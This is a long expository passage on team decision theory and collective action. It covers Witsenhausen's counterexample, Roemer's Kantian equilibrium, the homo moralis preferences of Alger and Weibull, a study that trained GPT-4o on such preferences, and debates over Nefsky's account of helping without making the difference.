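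A team can also get stuck at a sharp corner in G. Suppose two people each choose an effort between 0 and 1, and G is three times the smaller effort minus both efforts. In this weakest-link task, the average of two plans always does at least as well as the average of their results. But if both people choose 0.2, neither can gain by changing alone, because extra effort from one person is wasted. Any pair of equal efforts is person-by-person optimal, but only the pair at 1 is team-optimal.

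In very large teams, the person-by-person check rules out almost nothing. Sanjari and Yüksel consider infinitely many members who want to minimise an average loss. Changing the rules of any finite number of them leaves the average the same, so even a terrible plan can pass. Hedden found the same difficulty with infinitely many switches. To solve it, Sanjari and Yüksel find the team-optimal rules for a finite team and see what these approach as the team grows. Under suitable conditions, including convexity and members with interchangeable roles, this gives a team-optimal plan in which all members use the same rule.

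Without conditions like Radner's, finding the best rules can be very hard even for someone who knows the whole problem. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Varaiya thought in 1972 that designers would divide decisions among a team only when physical or institutional constraints forced them to, because calculating rules for one central decision-maker took much less work. He could find only two regularly cited applications, to airline reservations and a sales organisation.

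Members may also attend to only part of the team's loss. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* studies vehicles that belong to one carrier and share congested roads. The carrier wants to minimise total travel time, but each vehicle considers only its own. Even if these individual times add up to the carrier's total, each leaves out the delay the vehicle causes the others. The paper gives an exact condition under which such vehicles still reach the team-optimal plan, and a limit on how far from it they can end up otherwise.

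### When one act changes what another member sees

Radner's theorem assumes that no member's act affects another's information. In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed how much depends on this assumption, using a problem with only two members. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, set it out as follows:

1. Chance picks a number X0 from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
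2. The first member sees X0 exactly and adds any amount u1 to it, at a cost of k²u1². The result is X1.
3. The second member sees X1 only through noise with standard deviation 1, and subtracts any amount u2 at no cost.
4. The team also pays (X1 − u2)², the square of whatever remains.

The first member knows the number, but changing it adds to the team's loss. The second can change it without adding to the loss but doesn't know exactly what it is. The loss is quadratic and the random quantities are normally distributed, as in the cases where linear rules are best for a team with fixed information.

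In the classic version, σ is 5 and k is 0.2. The best linear rules give an expected loss of 0.96, whether the first member leaves about 96% of the number for the second to remove or only about 4%. Witsenhausen found a much better plan, in which the first member moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. The second can then almost always tell which of the two it is despite the noise, and subtracts it. The expected loss is about 0.404, nearly all of it from the first member's changes. Lu and Li used a computer search to find a plan with a loss of about 0.174.

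The linear plan that leaves 96% is nevertheless person-by-person optimal. If the second member subtracts about 0.96 times its reading, the first member's best reply is to leave about 96% of the number, and the second member's rule is the best reply to that. Neither can improve the result alone, because a code is useful only if one member sends it and the other reads it.

Although the loss here is convex in the members' acts, it is not convex in their decision rules. Each of the two best linear plans has an expected loss of 0.96, but averaging them would have the first member leave half of the number, and the expected loss would then be at least 1.11. Yüksel and Saldi therefore treat convexity as depending on who knows what as well as on the loss. Le Treust and Oechtering (2022) trace the difficulty to the first member's act, which serves both to change the number and to give the second member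 information about it. An agent that judged its act only by how far it moved the number towards zero would never find Witsenhausen's code.

Lu and Li proved that linear rules are always best when σ is at most 1/2, and that for larger σ they are best exactly when k is above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. At a σ of 5, the threshold is about 1.98, roughly ten times the classic value of k. Below the threshold, the first member's best rule is nonlinear and extremely complicated. As the number grows, the fraction of it that the rule leaves never settles towards a fixed value, so a wide class of well-behaved functions cannot describe the rule exactly. Lu and Li expect that approximating the best rules by computer may remain the most practical approach.

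Longer chains add further difficulties. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, study a line of members in which each one after the first sees only a noisy version of what the previous member left. Members in the middle must interpret one signal and send another with the same action. Even when only linear signals were allowed, a three-member chain had three plans that no small adjustment could improve. As Zhu and Başar varied the spread of the starting number, the best of the three changed abruptly at two points.

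A team can avoid all this if its members pass on what they saw. Varaiya reports a theorem by Ho and Chu that linear rules are again best in the quadratic, bell-curve case if any member whose observations depend on another's act also knows everything the other knew. There is then nothing left to signal. In Witsenhausen's problem, the first member could tell the second the original number and leave it unchanged. The second would then remove all of it without adding to the loss, which would be zero.

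## Choosing as if everyone chose the same way

In the large teams that Sanjari and Yüksel studied, members with interchangeable roles can reach an optimal plan by all using the same rule. A member who knows this can find its rule without a designer by universalising, which means asking which rule would be best if everyone in the same position used it.

Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, traces the idea in economics to Laffont (1975), who considered identical agents contributing to a public good, which benefits all of them whoever pays for it. If each agent chooses as though the others will contribute the same amount as it does, they provide the efficient amount of the good without a tax. Economists call such agents Kantian, after Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. The label is loose because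 these agents judge a principle by its results.

Most of this theory is about people who each want a high payoff for themselves, so free-riding comes into it.

### Kantian equilibrium

Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, turned universalising into a general way of solving games. The simplest version is in Roemer (2018), *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*. Suppose all agents choose an effort from the same range, and write Vi for agent i's payoff. An effort E* is a simple Kantian equilibrium if, for every agent i,

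Vi(E*, E*, ..., E*) ≥ Vi(E, E, ..., E) for every effort E.

In the usual test for a Nash equilibrium, an agent imagines changing its own effort while the others keep theirs fixed. Here it imagines everyone changing together. Roemer stresses that the agent's preferences stay the same. It still wants a high payoff for itself and needn't care about anyone else's, but it compares different outcomes than in the Nash test.

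Suppose ten agents each choose an effort e, and each receives the sum of all ten efforts minus half the square of its own:

payoff of agent i = (e1 + ... + e10) − ei²/2.

An agent that takes the others' efforts as given gains 1 from each extra unit of effort and loses ei, so it stops at an effort of 1. If all ten do this, each gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. A universalising agent instead chooses the common effort e that maximises 10e − e²/2, which is 10. If all ten do this, each gets 100 − 50 = 50.

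Roemer proves that a simple Kantian equilibrium is Pareto efficient if each agent's payoff always rises with the others' efforts, or always falls with them. (A plan is Pareto efficient if no other plan makes someone better off and nobody worse off.) When payoffs rise with the others' efforts, the proof goes:

1. Suppose everyone makes the Kantian effort E*, but some other plan would be better for at least one agent and worse for none.
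2. Take the agent who works hardest in that other plan, and raise everyone else's effort to the same level. This agent is now even better off, because the others are doing more. (If all the efforts were equal to begin with, take an agent who gains from the plan.)
3. This agent would therefore rather have everyone make that effort than E*. But E* was the common effort that every agent liked best, so the other plan can't exist.

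When payoffs fall with the others' efforts, as when people fish the same lake, the proof uses the agent who works least.

The theorem covers both under-provided public goods and over-used resources, but it is of little use to agents who share G. If every agent's payoff is G, the condition means that more effort from anyone always raises G or always lowers it, so the best plan is obvious without the theorem.

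### When universalising and maximising the total agree

In the ten-agent example, an agent who wanted the total payoff to be high would also choose an effort of 10. Each extra unit of effort adds 1 to the payoff of each of the ten agents and subtracts ei from the payoff of the agent who makes it, so it raises the total until ei reaches 10. This calculation doesn't depend on the others' efforts. An agent who considers their own effect on the total therefore chooses the same effort as one who universalises, and neither has to predict what the others will do.

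The same agreement appears in Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, where each purchase does a fixed amount of environmental damage. A selfish consumer in a large population ignores the damage, because almost all of it falls on other people. A fully universalising one buys only if the product is worth more to her than its price plus the whole of the damage, just as she would if she cared equally about everyone. (This supposes that she doesn't know of any environmental tax whose revenue goes back to consumers.)

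Universalising also gives no extra reason to act in some cases where a single act makes no difference, such as saving energy under a cap on emissions. Fosgerau and Weibull show that, if the cap is tight enough, universalising consumers who understand it may buy exactly as selfish consumers would, because everyone buying more would raise the price of permits without raising emissions.

### When some agents should stand aside

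The two methods give different results when the value of one contribution depends on how many other agents contribute. In the three-agent example, G is 2 if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does, so a universalising agent contributes. The group is then no longer stuck at 0, but one of the three contributions is wasted.

The agents can do better by universalising a probability. If each contributes with probability p, independently of the others, expected G is

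3p(1 − p)² × (−2) + 3p²(1 − p) × 4 + p³ × 2 = 24p² − 16p³ − 6p.

This reaches its maximum of about 2.41 when p is about 0.854. All three then contribute 62% of the time, exactly two contribute 32% of the time, and the group misses the threshold the other 6% of the time.

If the other two agents both use this probability, the chance that exactly one of them contributes is 1/4, which makes contributing and staying out equally good. No agent can therefore raise expected G by changing its own probability. But the same is true if all three use a probability of 0.146, which gives an expected G of −0.41, or if nobody contributes. An agent that checks only its own action cannot choose among these plans, while a universalising agent compares them and picks 0.854.

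Even so, 2.41 is well below the 4 that the group gets by assigning two agents to contribute and one to stay out. The table shows the same comparison for all four ways contributions can combine, using the values of G given at the start for three agents.

| Rule | Everyone takes the same action | Everyone uses the same probability | Best plan with assigned roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up | 3 | 3 | 3 |
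| Diminishing returns | 3 | 3.38 | 4 |
| Threshold | 2 | 2.41 | 4 |
| Matching | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Universalising works as well as any other plan when contributions add up. In matching problems, it rules out mixing the two sides but doesn't determine which side to choose. Under diminishing returns and thresholds, it falls short of the best plan, which requires agents to act differently from one another.

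Roemer finds something similar in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 0 if both co-operate and −0.25 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets −0.5. By his formula, each universalising player co-operates with probability 2/3 and gets 1/12 on average. This is better than the 0 they would get by always co-operating, because a single defection raises their combined payoff from 0 to 0.5. If they could toss a coin to decide who defects, each would get 0.25 on average.

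### Homo moralis

People might universalise only in part. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe someone who gives some weight to her own payoff and some to what would happen if everyone acted as she does. Let π(x, y) be the payoff from playing x against someone who plays y. Her utility is

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x),

where κ, her degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 she is selfish, and at 1 she universalises completely.

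With more than two players, she evaluates her choice as if each of the others would switch to it with probability κ. In the ten-agent example, her best effort is therefore 1 + 9κ. If all ten have a κ of 0.5, each makes an effort of 5.5 and gets about 39.9, which is three quarters of the way from the 9.5 each gets when κ is 0 to the 50 each gets when κ is 1.

Alger and Weibull derive this utility from an argument about evolution. They imagine a large population whose members meet in pairs and can't see each other's preferences. People act on their preferences, but the payoff π determines which preferences spread. People with the same preferences may meet more often than they would by chance, because they are related, live near each other or share a culture. Let m be the chance that a rare newcomer meets another newcomer of the same type instead of someone from the majority. If the majority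 plays y, a newcomer who plays x earns on average

(1 − m) × π(x, y) + m × π(x, x).

This is the utility of homo moralis with m in place of κ. If the majority's κ equals m, its members already play the strategy that scores highest on this measure, so a newcomer who does anything else earns less. When people meet entirely at random, m is 0 and selfishness is stable.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, found a counterexample to the theorem in a game where the larger of two efforts counts for more, and m and κ are both 1/2. The majority always chooses an effort of 1.5 and earns 3.75. Newcomers who choose at random between 1.45 and 1.55 earn about 3.7512, so they can spread. The theorem holds again if such newcomers can't arise. A more serious problem is that homo moralis may no longer be stable once pairs can settle into different roles, whereas ordinary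 altruists, who add m times the other person's payoff to their own, still are. As in the threshold example, the trouble is that asking what would happen if both did the same leaves out the plans in which one works and the other rests.

Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that the argument explains human morality, because people don't live among relatives more than other animals do, they behave morally towards strangers, and they are unusually good at working out what others want. Even a correct evolutionary account would explain only why people universalise. An agent that wants G to be high needs a reason to think that universalising will raise it.

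### What counts as the same action?

The three agents could all follow the same rule, "contribute if your number is 1 or 2", and G would then be 4. So the result of universalising depends on how the agent describes what it is doing. In their 2012 draft of *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull read Kant's principle as ruling out instructions that depend on a person's role. For games in which players have different positions, however, they suppose that each player is equally likely to be in any position, as Grillo explains. A player then chooses one rule that covers every position.

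This lets universalising agents assign roles if they can see their numbers and agree on the numbering. They still face a tie, because "contribute if your number is 2 or 3" works just as well. A rule can also be too specific to be useful. If an agent universalises "everyone with my serial number stays out", the rule applies to nobody else, so universalising it achieves nothing.

When agents differ in skill, wealth or tastes, they won't agree on the effort they would like everyone to make, so it is harder to say what counts as the same action. Roemer therefore compares changes in effort instead of efforts. A plan is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no agent would like to multiply everybody's effort by any common factor. Someone considering fishing 5% longer asks whether she would like everyone to fish 5% longer. If all the efforts are above zero and the game meets the condition of his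 first theorem, such a plan is Pareto efficient. The efforts have to be above zero because multiplying zero effort by any factor leaves it at zero, so a plan in which nobody does anything passes the test automatically.

Multiplying everyone's time by the same factor works for fishers who each keep their own catch, but not for hunters who divide theirs equally. Roemer has each hunter ask whether she would like everyone to add or subtract the same amount of time. A hunter who wants a two-hour nap has to imagine the whole party napping for two hours. The right notion of "the same" depends on how the group divides what it produces. Roemer thinks that people naturally ask what they would like everyone to do, but he offers these more complicated versions as advice, not as a claim about how people think. A planner who wanted to give a fishing community the answer would have to know what its members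 prefer.

Grillo objects that an agent can lose by following this advice. In his example, two people have incomes of 1 and 3 and can pay into a public good. Each person's payoff is the total paid in multiplied by the income that person has left.

| Plan | Paid in by each | Payoffs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested best replies | 0 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Multiplicative Kantian equilibrium | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 3 | 4 |
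| Equal gains | 0.19 and 1.81 | 1.63 and 2.38 | 4 |

The poorer person does worse in the Kantian plan than when both are selfish. Grillo proposes that two people act alike when their actions together give them equal gains over the selfish outcome, which leads to the plan in the last row. To apply this definition, they must be able to compare one person's gains with the other's.

If the agents share G and G is the sum of the payoffs, the last two plans are both team-optimal and nobody has a complaint. But Grillo's proposal then gives no guidance either. When every agent's payoff is G, all agents gain equally from any given joint plan, so every combination of actions counts as alike. The agents must again look for the best joint plan, as in team reasoning.

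### Why should one choice stand for everyone's?

An agent's choice usually doesn't cause anyone else to make the same one. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes that Kantian concern has much the same mathematical effect as magical thinking, the false belief that one's own action influences the other person's. Fosgerau and Weibull reply that κ describes a preference. Their consumer knows that others won't copy her, but ranks her options by what would happen if some did.

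That is a good defence of a moral consumer's rationality, but it doesn't help an agent whose only aim is a high G. Regan's example of two people with buttons shows why. G is 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. Suppose Whiff is certain that Poof won't push, and evaluates G as homo moralis would. Pushing scores (1 − κ) × 0 + κ × 10, and not pushing scores 6. If κ is above 0.6, Whiff pushes and G falls from 6 to 0. If κ is below 0.6, he rightly doesn't push, but two people like him can then stay at 6 when they could have had 10. So no value of κ both moves two such people from 6 to 10 and stops Whiff from pushing alone.

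An agent that wants a high G therefore needs reason to think that the others will choose as it does. Roemer accepts this. He says that the Nash equilibrium is the rational solution to a game that people really play only once, with no history behind it. People ask the Kantian question when they are all in the same position and experience has taught them to trust each other. Since they are in the same position, they will all find the same answer, and trust gives them reason to expect the others to act on it.

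The objection doesn't apply when agents' choices are in fact correlated. If Whiff and Poof are copies of one deterministic program with the same input, either both will push or neither will, so comparing 10 with 6 covers every possible outcome. If Poof is a copy only with probability κ, and otherwise won't push, then pushing has an expected G of 10κ. Whiff should push when κ is above 0.6. This is the same threshold as before, but it is now based on a belief that may be true. How closely the choices of real agents are correlated is an empirical question.

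This also makes the result for three agents look more reasonable. Three identical copies that can randomise separately but have nothing to tell them apart can't assign roles, so their best plan is for each to contribute with probability 0.854.

### Being taken advantage of

In the ten-agent example, if nine agents universalise and one is selfish, the selfish agent gets 90.5 and each of the others gets 41. A lone universaliser among nine selfish agents gets −31, although her extra effort raises the group's total payoff from 95 to 135.5.

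Roemer answers that people's willingness to co-operate may depend on how many others are co-operating. Some people always co-operate, some never do, and those he calls conditional Kantians co-operate once enough others do. For example, someone might recycle only after seeing that 40% of the neighbourhood does. This condition protects them from co-operating when few others do, but it can also make their co-operation fragile. If every worker joins a strike only because all the others have, a few crossing the picket line can lead the rest to follow.

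Members of a team with a shared G wouldn't want to take advantage of each other, but one might break down or misunderstand the task. What the rest should do then depends on how contributions combine. In the ten-agent example, the other nine should continue at 10, because each unit of their effort is worth as much as before. In the threshold example, an agent that learns that one of the others can't contribute should stop contributing with probability 0.854 and contribute for certain if it expects the third agent to do so. Universalising gives the right answer here only if the agent includes the breakdown in its description of the situation and asks again what everyone still able to act should do. This is close to Regan's advice to co-operate with whoever else is co-operating.

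### Training a language model on homo moralis

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to choose as homo moralis would. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. For each of 400 sets of payoffs, they calculated the best strategy for someone with a κ of 0.5 and wrote out the reasoning that leads to it. They then trained the model on these worked answers. They trained a second copy on 400 answers that were best for a selfish player.

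Before training, GPT-4o co-operated in 97% of cases as first player and in 98% as second player after the first had co-operated, whatever the payoffs. Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function to its choices and estimated a κ of only 0.05, because a model that always co-operates isn't responding to what would happen if everyone did. Instructing the model to balance self-interest with Kantian morality changed its average behaviour but didn't make it respond properly to the payoffs. After training, the estimate of κ rose to 0.41.

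The trained model still co-operated in most games. In one exception, two co-operators get 45 each, while a lone defector gets 90 and the other player gets 10, so one defection raises the combined payoff from 90 to 100. A player who may be first or second, and who wants the best rule for both positions, should co-operate when first and defect when second. The trained model co-operated 90% of the time as first player and 32% of the time as second player after the first had co-operated. In a game where mutual co-operation gave the higher combined payoff, 110 against 100, it co-operated every time in both positions.

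The training didn't instil the intended preferences cleanly. The model kept a strong aversion to ending up ahead of the other player, which the utility function behind the worked answers didn't include. The selfish copy had an estimated κ of 0.17 when it should have been 0. In theory, homo moralis can universalise without expecting others to follow, but the moral model also came to expect more co-operation. Its estimate of the share of first players who co-operate rose from 53% before training to 85% after, although the worked answers assumed 33%.

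Lu and colleagues then had pairs of models set prices for competing products, in three runs of 300 rounds for each pairing and prompt. Two selfish firms that met once would each charge 1.47, and two firms acting as one would charge 1.93. A firm that asks what it would earn if both charged the same price should move towards 1.93, so homo moralis should charge more than a selfish firm. The moral models instead charged less than the selfish ones, and often slightly less than 1.47 when the prompt encouraged competition. Lower prices would help customers, but universalising between the two firms should raise prices. The models had learned to universalise, at least roughly, in games like those they trained on, but they did not do so when setting prices.

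## Helping and taking part without making the difference

A voter whose candidate wins by a million votes may believe that she helped, even though he would have won without her. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, thinks the voter may be right, and rejects the common assumption that an act can help bring something about only if it might make the difference. People who vote in large elections rarely think their ballot will decide the result, yet many vote because they think doing so makes some small but real progress towards the result they want.

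She needs this idea because she thinks no single pint in Parfit's water cart changes how anyone feels. That can't be true of every pint if G is a single number. But the idea might still guide an agent whose chance of making the difference is tiny or hard to estimate.

### When a contribution is superfluous

Playing a part in causing a result isn't enough to count as helping. In one of Nefsky's examples, a driver finds that her parking meter is paid until six and adds more coins, although she knows that parking is free after six. The police see a time later than six on the meter and don't give her a ticket. Her coins are part of the reason she doesn't get one, but they don't help, because they are superfluous.

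James Fanciullo sets out Nefsky's exact conditions in *What Is the Point of Helping?*. Suppose an act of type X could be part of what causes a result Y. The act could help to bring about Y if and only if, when the agent performs it, Y might still fail to occur at least partly because there are too few acts of type X. This requires three things:

1. Y might occur.
2. Y might fail to occur.
3. If Y fails, a lack of acts of type X might be at least part of the reason.

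The driver's coins don't meet the last condition. She could still get a ticket for parking over the line, but not for a lack of money in the meter.

*The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) gives another case. Passengers on a leaking ship bail water with buckets, but infallible pumps will start just before it is too late to save the ship. If the passengers bail fast enough, their work is part of what keeps the ship afloat, but it is superfluous because the pumps would have saved the ship anyway.

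These conditions determine whether an act could help. It actually helps only if Y occurs and the act is part of its cause. Someone who doesn't know whether the conditions hold still has a reason to act, given what she knows.

### Why taking part is not enough

A simpler view is that people should take part in groups that do good, whether or not their own acts are useful. Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren proposed a version of this in 2020, in which people take part if they add to the quantity the result depends on, such as the water in the cart, and enough others do too.

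Nefsky replied in 2023 with the case of two starving hikers beside a vending machine. Granola bars are four dollars each, and the machine gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten-dollar bill, and a third has only a quarter. The two bills together buy three bars, and adding the quarter would not buy a fourth. The quarter's owner would be taking part by adding to the money in the machine, but this seems to be no reason to put it in.

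Nefsky also argues that taking part gives people no reason to contribute enough. Someone who pours a single drop into the cart takes part just as much as someone who pours a pint, but if everybody gave one drop, the men would stay thirsty. She compares this to a concert, where a listener who stretches out over two seats doesn't take part any more than before.

Finally, Nefsky imagines that a reliable machine will fill the cart after everyone has had a chance to pour. A person who pours still takes part, but the cart will be filled whether or not they pour. She thinks people have more reason to pour when the cart might not be filled. This must be right for agents who share G, unless G includes the value of doing something together.

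### The third contributor, before and after

In the three-agent example, let Y be the result worth 8, which occurs once two agents contribute. Y does not include the 2 that each contribution uses up, so that is a separate consideration to weigh against helping.

Once two agents have contributed, the result is certain and a third contribution is superfluous. Before anyone has acted, the result might fail for lack of contributions, so all three agents could help. If all three contribute at once, each has helped on Nefsky's account, although one contribution is wasted. The account therefore implies that an agent has a reason to contribute when it acts at the same time as the others, but not when it arrives after two have contributed.

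The table compares Nefsky's conditions with the expected own difference of contributing.

| What the third agent knows about the other two | Could its contribution help? | Expected own difference |
|---|---|---|
| Both have contributed | No | -2 |
| Both have refused | No | -2 |
| One has contributed and one has refused | Yes | 6 |
| Each will contribute with probability 0.5, independently | Yes | 2 |
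| Each will contribute with probability 0.9, independently | Yes | -0.56 |
| Both will contribute or both will stay out, with equal chances | Yes | -2 |

A "yes" doesn't mean that the agent should contribute, because the reason to help can be weaker than the reasons against contributing. According to Asker, Nefsky thinks three things make the reason to help stronger: a more important result, a larger causal contribution and, more tentatively, chances of success closer to even. But in the last row the chances are exactly even, and the third agent's contribution is still certain to be wasted, because it isn't needed if the others both contribute and isn't enough if they both stay out.

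### Machines and accidents

Fanciullo's main objection uses a case like the one in the last row. Instead of other people with pints, a single mechanism will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. Adding one's own pint seems pointless either way. But Nefsky's conditions seem to hold, because the men might stay thirsty for lack of water.

Nefsky could answer that her third condition is about a lack of acts, and a mechanism doesn't act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 separate mechanisms, each as likely to release its pint as a person would be. If that answer were right, someone would have a reason to pour alongside 9,999 people but none alongside 9,999 mechanisms, even if everyone else on Earth were dying of thirst in the desert. Fanciullo finds this implausible.

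For an agent that wants G to be high, it matters whether the other contributions rise and fall together, but not whether they come from people or machines. A single mechanism allows only two totals, and one more pint may be useless at both. With separate mechanisms, many totals are possible, including some at which another pint would matter.

Fanciullo has another objection for readers who think people and machines differ. Suppose the other people have no intention of giving, but are standing on a slippery floor and may fall and spill their water into the cart. Spilling is something they do, so Nefsky's conditions hold as they do with willing givers. Yet he thinks the reason to add a pint seems weaker. He suggests that the reason depends on whether the others are willing to contribute if enough people are willing.

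This may be true of what people owe each other, but water relieves thirst equally well whether it was donated or spilled into the cart. In his 1988 draft, Parfit asks how it could matter morally whether the water already in the cart came from other people or from rain. The others' willingness can still affect G indirectly, because willing givers may make up a shortfall if they notice one.

### Helping in proportion to expected benefit

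In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) point out that most writers ask only whether someone should contribute to a cause at all. People also have to choose between causes. A volunteer might have to choose between working for a candidate for governor who is far ahead and working for a candidate for the state legislature in a close race. The office of governor matters more, but the volunteer is more useful in the close race.

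They conclude that any account must meet a proportionality requirement: other things being equal, the strength of a reason to contribute is proportional to the contribution's expected benefits. Their main case against Nefsky is a worker who can help to organise a union on either the day shift or the night shift:

- The day shift needs three organisers. Three other people will come forward if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50% chance, and otherwise none will.
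- The night shift needs four organisers. The worker has a 50% chance of persuading three other people to join.

On the day shift, the worker will be either an unnecessary fourth organiser or the only one. On the night shift, the worker has a 50% chance of being the fourth organiser the shift needs. The worker should clearly choose the night shift. But if the two unions are equally valuable, Nefsky's three factors give equally strong reasons to help on either shift, because on both the worker would be one of four organisers in an effort with a 50% chance of success.

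Nye and colleagues trace the problem to how Nefsky measures a causal contribution. One measure is how large a part an act plays among the causes that together produce the result, and another is how far the result depends on the act. To show that dependence matters, they imagine two poisoned people, one who needs one dart of antidote to survive and one who needs two. Rescuers have already fired one dart at each, and you have the last dart. It would be all that the first person needs but only half of what the second needs, so the first measure favours firing it at the first person, who will survive anyway. Nefsky doesn't state that she uses the first measure, but Nye and colleagues think it fits best with what she says.

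Nye and colleagues would keep the idea of helping and measure help by how easily the act could have made the difference. Someone voting in a US presidential election with even odds might have a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it, but a 50% chance of helping, to a very small degree, the better candidate win. They suspect that many people would find the second description a better reason to vote. But the degree of help is proportional to the chance of deciding the election, so this version ranks acts exactly as expected own difference does. The new description therefore does not improve the choices of an agent that already wants G to be high.

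In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks also links helping to changing the probability of the result. He thinks people are obliged to contribute only if their prospect of helping is good enough and they can raise that probability to an appropriate extent.

Nefsky objects that a small chance of making a difference can give a reason so weak that convenience outweighs it. Asker replies that the same is true of a small chance of helping. For example, a shopper who gives up chicken may contribute a little to closing factory farms, but new laws or alternative foods could matter far more. Nefsky could say that being able to help is a strong reason in itself, however small the help, but a defender of expected difference could then say the same about any chance of making a difference. Asker does accept that Nefsky's account covers cases without thresholds, if there are any.

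Asker also asks what counts as an act of type X. A single drop counts if X is "adding water", but nine tenths of a pint doesn't count if X is "adding a pint". Nye and colleagues apply this problem to the vending machine. If X is "inserting money", the useless quarter passes Nefsky's test, because the hikers might go hungry for lack of inserted money.

Nefsky's 2023 paper partly answers this. She says an account can allow a reason to add a single molecule if the reason to add a pint is substantially stronger. Asker agrees that varying the strength of reasons would help a lot, but the account would then need a good measure of strength, which Nye and colleagues find missing.

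Her view of obligation also makes the objection that reasons to help are weak less serious. She thinks people must avoid flying and driving enough of the time, not on every possible occasion, so no single reason to help has to be decisive. For a team, though, it matters who acts when. Suppose the three agents face their threshold repeatedly and each contributes two thirds of the time. G is 4 every time if they take turns staying out, but averages less than 2 if each decides at random.

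### Acts that harm only together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit counts among the mistakes in moral mathematics the assumption that an act can be right or wrong only because of its own effects. On his view, if a set of acts jointly harms someone, belonging to that set can make an act wrong, even if no single act in it does any harm. In his example, two men shoot Parfit at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man makes a difference to whether Parfit dies, because the other man's shot would have killed him anyway.

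Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, reads Parfit as saying that each man's shot belongs to the harmful set because it has a causal relation to the death, even though it makes no difference to whether the death occurs. That relation, rather than mere membership in the set, may be what makes the act wrong, and a consequentialist could accept this without holding that the set itself does the harm. On this reading, Parfit was close to Nefsky in looking for a causal role other than making the difference. But the two men can have this role even when the death is already certain, whereas an act can't help in Nefsky's sense once the result is certain.

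Parfit had given up the appeal to sets by 1988. He judged that, given all the facts, the two men acted wrongly together but not individually, as Whiff and Poof do when neither pushes. Whether each man deserves blame depends on what that man intended. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because his agreement made the other more likely to shoot.

He gave two reasons for going back to assessing single acts. First, deciding who belongs to a harmful group means leaving out people whose acts have no effect. Second, the strength of each member's reason depends on the effect of one more act, not on an average share of the harm.

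His draft also separates two ways of being stuck, a "Flat Valley" and a "Lower Peak". If contributions used no resources in the three-agent example, G would be 0 with no contributors or one, and 8 with two or three. Having no contributors would then be a flat valley, because a lone contribution would leave G unchanged, and even the slightest chance that another agent would join would be reason enough to try. If each contribution uses resources worth 2, a lone contribution lowers G, so having no contributors is a lower peak. The advice to contribute because it might help is therefore safe when contributions use no resources, but otherwise the agent needs to know how likely its contribution is to help.

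### What one contributor can intend

People who do something together usually seem to intend the whole of it. When two friends carry a sofa upstairs, each seems to intend that they carry it there together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a problem David Velleman found with this. To intend something is to settle that one will do it, so people can intend only what they think is up to them. But if Ann intends that she and Ben have dinner together, she seems to be settling what Ben will do, even though dinner is a shared activity only if Ben has a say.

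Velleman proposes that each of them intend the dinner on condition that the other does too. Critics reply that if each intention depends on the other, it may be just as reasonable for neither person to act. The three agents who each stay out because the others do are in a similar position.

Michael Bratman thinks Ann can intend that she and Ben have dinner if she can reasonably predict that Ben will do his part, just as someone can intend to work on a tan this afternoon if the forecast is for sun. He thinks that to share an intention, they must also intend that their plans fit together. If two people intend to paint their house but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, they don't yet share an intention. Three agents could likewise all intend that two of them produce the result, while each plans to be one of the two. Their plans won't fit together until they settle who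 stays out.

Christopher Kutz requires only that each person intend to do their own part. This avoids Velleman's difficulty, but it may leave out the commitment to the joint activity. If someone's part in a walk is to keep up a certain pace, they could do that while tripping their companion. If "part" instead means a part in something shared, the definition is circular. Team reasoning might help, since it identifies the intention by the question that led to it. Nefsky separately objects that a person who thinks a pint is useless has no reason to see pouring it as doing their part. If expressing support is enough, they could just as well hold up a banner.

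Even so, an agent can do its part in a plan without contributing. If the three agents agree that one of them will stay out, that agent does its part by staying out. It hasn't helped, in Nefsky's sense, to produce the result, but it has kept G at 4.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, try to explain joint action without any special intention. They start from the fact that leaves can together block a drain that no single leaf blocks. Similarly, actions can collectively have a goal if some state, structure or situation coordinates them in a way that would normally bring the goal about. An intention could coordinate them, but for ants that farm fungus, scent marks and other signals could do so.

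They compare two pairs of bear hunters. In one pair, the hunters come from villages on opposite sides of a mountain and don't know about each other. They happen to shoot the same bear at the same time, and it takes both shots to kill it. In the other pair, two friends hide in a tree together and shoot a bear at the same time, and again it takes both shots. All four hunters want a bear dead, but only the friends coordinate their actions, so agents can share an objective without acting jointly. Three agents who each estimate what the others will do and then choose by the difference their own action would make are like the villagers, and an agreed rota would make them more like the friends.

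Butterfill and Sinigaglia admit that listeners at their talks disagreed about almost every such example, so they offer the account as a hypothesis, to be tested by finding out what coordinates people's actions. They also allow that there may be several kinds of joint action. Critics may still show that cooperation or commitment is essential.

### When acting together is the good

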